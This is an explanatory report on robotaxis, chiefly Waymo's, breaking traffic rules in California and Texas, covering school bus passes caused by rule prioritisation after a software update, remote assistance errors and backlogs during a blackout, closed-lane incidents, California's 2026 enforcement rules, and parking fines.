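A regulator could keep the outcome-based approach and still make manufacturers publish the numbers they chose, such as the gap their vehicles leave behind a lorry or the speed at which they pass parked vans. Outsiders could then compare companies and object to a figure before anyone is hurt. Police catch some bad choices later, through measures such as California's notices to robotaxi companies, but mainly those an officer can see from the roadside.

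Publishing a number doesn't help much if the manufacturer chose it to suit its own sensors. The EU's parking rules define the "smallest relevant object" as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, and the manufacturer specifies what that is. Testers then put an object of that size in the car's path. If the system can't detect a crawling baby, the manufacturer could specify a standing toddler and the car could pass. The approval authority could prevent this, because it sets the pass marks and can ask for additional tests, but someone there would have to notice that the baby had been left out.

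## Robotaxis that broke traffic law in California and Texas

The United States has no federal equivalent of the approval that the UN regulation requires. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) explains that manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the federal regulator, NHTSA, investigates when something goes wrong. NHTSA's files are therefore among the best evidence of how encoded rules fail on public roads.

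Most of the known cases involve Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo had about 4,000 robotaxis in November 2026, according to *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026). The cars work under mission supervision, since remote staff can answer queries from a car but don't steer it.

When a robotaxi breaks a traffic rule, its software may lack the rule, encode it incorrectly, give something else priority over it, or fail to detect that it applies. These faults look the same to a bystander but need different fixes.

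### Passing stopped school buses

All 50 states require drivers to stop for a stopped school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus. This rule is among the easiest traffic rules to encode because it has no vague terms and the bus's lights and stop arm show when it applies.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A Waymo car came out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped school bus and halted. It then steered round the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side. Waymo told ConsumerAffairs, in *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, that the lights and the stop sign weren't visible from the car's angle. If so, the car didn't recognise that the rule applied, though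 a human driver would probably have realised it did from seeing the children.

Waymo's engineers then found a different cause, which the company explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025):

1. A car stops, or starts to stop, for a school bus.
2. The software also has features that keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses.
3. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the car predicts what other road users intend. As a result, it sometimes concluded that it was in the bus's way.
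4. The car drove on to get out of the way, while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

The software had a rule to stay stopped, but it gave higher priority to not impeding the bus. Earlier software had the same aim of not impeding the bus but did not cause this behaviour. A bad ranking can therefore be harmless until an update to another part of the software triggers it, and engineers who retest only the updated part may miss the problem.

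The repair was legally a recall, though no car went back to a garage. Waymo had sent new software to all 3,067 affected vehicles before it filed the recall.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates its cars |
| 20 November | Austin's school district, which has listed 19 incidents, asks Waymo not to drive while children board and leave buses |
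| 1 December | A Waymo car passes another bus in Austin, the 20th case |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |
| 23 January 2026 | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, opens its own inquiry; Austin's count is 23 |
| November 2026 | NHTSA opens a "recall query" into whether the repair worked |

The later Austin counts come from CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) and Education Week (2026). In an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), NHTSA's Tanya Topka asked whether Waymo would stop driving during the hours the district had named. The district told CBS News that Waymo refused.

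The fault in the recall report can't explain every case. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all from 25 September to 14 November, but Austin alone had listed 19 incidents by 20 November. Atlanta's public schools reported six incidents from May to November 2025, but the faulty release didn't come out until August. On 1 December, after the repair, the car in Austin passed the bus after its red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, according to the district's police chief in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* (2025).

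NHTSA's query covers 2,895 vehicles. The regulator found that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the repair, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). News reports still give the November 2025 counts of 19 incidents in Austin and six in Atlanta, so NHTSA is presumably relying on later reports as well. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That is encouraging, although schools were closed for about a third of that time.

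### A wrong answer from a person

One incident after the repair had a human cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on the other side of the road. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms.

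The software contained the relevant traffic rule, and the car stopped and requested help from a human assistant. The assistant, who was viewing the scene on a screen, misjudged whether it met the rule's conditions. The NTSB has not yet determined why.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for some 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars. About half work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Some members of Congress object to this, but moving the work to the United States wouldn't have prevented the mistake in Austin. Using assistants abroad also adds little delay. Waymo puts the delay at 250 milliseconds for assistants abroad and 150 for those in the US, according to The Verge.

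Waymo told Congress that its cars can reject an assistant's suggestions, as Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports. Senator Markey's office (2026) thinks the Austin case casts doubt on industry claims that cars ignore dangerous advice. A car can check whether a suggested manoeuvre would cause a collision, but in this case the assistant gave it false information that, if true, would have made driving on legal. A safer design would keep the car stopped whenever its cameras appear to detect flashing lights, until a second person agrees that it can move.

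### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers and turned off traffic lights at major junctions, according to Fortune (2025). Waymo's software had a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes asked a remote assistant for confirmation, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, as Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains.

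The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that the robotaxis stopped in the street for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call. The mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive.

In an invented example, ten assistants look after 300 cars and need 30 seconds per answer, so together they can give 20 answers a minute. On a normal evening each car asks once an hour, which makes 5 requests a minute, and the assistants are idle most of the time. In a blackout each car asks after every 10 minutes of driving, so requests can reach 30 a minute and a queue forms.

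- At first, all 300 cars are driving and send 300 / 10 = 30 requests a minute. The queue grows by 10 cars a minute.
- A waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue grows more slowly as it gets longer. It stops growing when 200 cars are driving, because they send 200 / 10 = 20 requests a minute.
- The other 100 cars are standing in the street. At 20 answers a minute, each waits 100 / 20 = 5 minutes.

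Ten more assistants would prevent the queue, but they would have little to do on other evenings. Halving the software's requests for help would also prevent it, since 300 cars would then send only 15 requests a minute. However, some cars would then cross junctions without a check when one would have been worthwhile.

The total workload in San Francisco doesn't look impossible. If all 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer, that would have been 58 hours of work, or 50 minutes for 70 assistants. (Waymo's figure of 70 dates from two months later and covers all its cities.) The problem was more likely a burst of requests, slower answers than usual, or too few free assistants.

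The order in which assistants answer the cars also matters. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. If the first car in a blocked lane is ninetieth in the queue for help, answering the cars behind it sooner does not let them move. An assistant who sees each car separately may not know which one to free first.

The cars seem to have lacked an adequate rule for what to do when a question went unanswered. For example, a car could wait 30 seconds, then treat the junction as a four-way stop and cross if it was clear, and otherwise pull over. Waymo eventually directed its fleet to pull over and park. It later began an update that gives the cars more information about regional power cuts, according to Smart Cities Dive.

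### Emergency scenes and closed lanes

CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* reports that San Francisco's fire department has complained repeatedly about driverless cars entering emergency zones. In Austin, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting, according to Jacobs in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*. In August 2023, cars from Waymo's former competitor Cruise blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine, after which Cruise agreed to halve its fleet.

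These accounts don't explain why the cars failed. A driver must make way for an ambulance, but a car boxed in by traffic may recognise the siren and have nowhere to go. Fire hoses and a police officer's hand signal are a different problem, because the car has to recognise that ordinary right of way no longer applies.

On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. A recall of all 3,871 cars followed. The recall filing, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), lists the cause as "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failure to recognise the construction zone, or both. So either avoiding other hazards took priority over the rule against entering closed lanes, or the cars didn't recognise that the rule applied, or both.

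Waymo updated the software and its cars returned to freeways in July. In the autumn, three of them entered a closed construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame. In early November, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 so a crew could clear debris. Several officers had to block it with their cars. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state as an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026).

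As with the school buses, the violations continued after a repair. Waymo may have fixed one cause and left others, since a car can miss a closure in many ways. For example, it might recognize a closure marked with cones but miss one where patrol cars slow the traffic without cones.

### A U-turn and nobody to ticket

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, watched a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn at a traffic light. They stopped it but couldn't issue a ticket. "Our citation books don't have a box for robot," the department wrote, as Land Line's *Driverless vehicle dodges ticket* (2025) reports. The officers contacted the company instead.

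The reports don't give the cause of the U-turn. The software's map may have lacked the ban, or the car may have missed a sign. California law had an enforcement gap, because police could ticket only an actual driver. Texas and Arizona let officers cite a driverless car's registered owner, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Can driverless cars get tickets?* (2025). Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) reports that Austin's school district has issued Waymo several $300 citations.

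California's rules for robotaxis that break traffic law took effect on 1 July 2026. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* and the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* describe the main ones.

| Situation | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| An officer sees a driverless car break a traffic rule | The officer may issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the company |
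| The company receives a notice | It must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours |
| The officer marks the behaviour as dangerous | The company has 24 hours |
| An emergency official calls the company | Trained staff must answer within 30 seconds |
| Officials close an area by electronic order | The company's cars must leave within two minutes |

The rules set no penalty for a notice of noncompliance, according to the Assembly's paper. The DMV reviews the incident and can restrict or suspend the company's permit if violations continue. If an officer stops a car, the notice goes in the compartment with the registration papers, and the DMV relies on the company to forward it. A company that doesn't forward it can lose its permit, according to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026).

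Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicle safety, argues in Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026) that the record of violations may matter more than any penalty. He says a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large technology company, while documented violations let the DMV act on patterns. The public can't yet check whether the DMV is doing this, because there seems to be no published count of the notices issued by early December 2026. The reported reasons for the freeway ban are specific incidents, not a number of notices.

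The DMV imposed the ban under another power in the new rules. Previously, it could only suspend or revoke a whole permit. It can now limit a company's fleet, hours, area or types of road, which in effect shrinks the operational design domain until the company shows that its software can handle the wider domain.

The deadlines for emergencies may be hard to meet. A car going 25 miles per hour travels 1.3 kilometres in two minutes, which is plenty on an empty street, but during the blackout many cars couldn't have moved at all. Answering the phone promptly also doesn't help unless the person who answers can get the car to move.

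Companies must now report "immobilizations", but only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it away, in person or remotely. This doesn't seem to cover a car that blocks a junction for ten minutes and then continues after a remote assistant confirms that it may go. Many of the 1,593 stops during the blackout may have been like this.

The rules do rank safety above obeying the Vehicle Code. Manufacturers must certify that their cars are designed to obey the code except where breaking it is necessary to make occupants or other road users safer. Like the defence of necessity, this exception doesn't cover saving time, and it would hardly excuse driving past a school bus's stop arm to get out of the bus's way.

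### Fewer crashes and broken rules

Waymo answers complaints about violations with its safety record. It told CBS News in December 2025 that its cars have one-fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers and one-twelfth as many crashes that injure pedestrians. These are the company's figures, but the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) also found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Waymo says that its cars have also done better than human drivers around school buses since the repair. Five human drivers also illegally passed the bus in Austin on 12 January, which gives this claim some support.

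A low overall crash rate doesn't show that the cars are safe around school buses, since they spend very little time near them. The absence of collisions in the reported cases doesn't show it either. Even if each illegal pass had a one-in-ten chance of hitting a child, there would be a 7% chance of 25 passes without a collision. The real risk is surely much lower than that, but there are too few reported passes to measure it.

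The safety record is relevant to whether Waymo should have stopped driving at school hours. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pause moves 100,000 miles of trips a month to human drivers, who injure someone once every million miles, while Waymo does so once every five million. The pause would then cause 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08 extra injuries a month, or about one a year. If the robotaxis would otherwise have illegally passed four school buses a month, each pass would need a 2% chance of injuring a child for the pause to prevent as many injuries as it caused. On these numbers, Waymo's refusal to pause was defensible if all injuries count equally.

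But the district had reasons that this sum leaves out. Children learn that traffic stops when a school bus's stop arm comes out, and some of them stop looking. A fault in one software release also affects the whole fleet, whereas a careless driver is only one person. An update reaches the whole fleet too, though, and no one could correct thousands of careless drivers in 12 days. A good crash record is a strong argument for letting robotaxis on the road, but it doesn't entitle a company to choose which laws its cars obey.

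A car might also obey every precise rule and still drive carelessly. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, which involves more than speed limits. Waymo says its car braked hard and so hit the child at a much lower speed. That may well be true, but a careful driver might have been going more slowly to begin with.

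### Parking tickets as a running cost

Waymo received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in the first six and a half months of 2026, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026) reports $957,008 in fines since the start of 2025, compared with $65,065 for 2024. Some of the increase is due to the service's rapid growth over the same period.

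Waymo's parking fines in San Francisco average about $115 each and, at the 2026 rate, total roughly $72,000 a month. By September 2025, Waymo was making over a million passenger trips a month in California, so the fines add about 7 cents to the cost of each trip.

At $115 a ticket, a company might reasonably decide to stop illegally and pay the fines. Suppose a passenger wants to get out where the only free space is reserved for tour buses, and the nearest legal space is four minutes away. If one in fifty stops in the tour bus space leads to a ticket, the expected fine per stop is $115 / 50 = $2.30. Four minutes of a robotaxi's time on a busy evening may be worth more than that, and the passenger will be happier. Delivery firms with human drivers make the same calculation.

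There is no direct evidence that Waymo does this. It says it is working to improve its parking, and it pays the fines through a city programme for fleets. But 2,038 of the tickets were for using spaces reserved for particular vehicles, such as tour buses, and 577 came from one stretch of road near Pier 39. A company could avoid tickets there by removing the stretch from its list of stopping places. Either nobody noticed the pattern for a long time, or Waymo put convenience ahead of the parking rule. If fines rose with each repeat offence at the same address, putting convenience first would be much more expensive.
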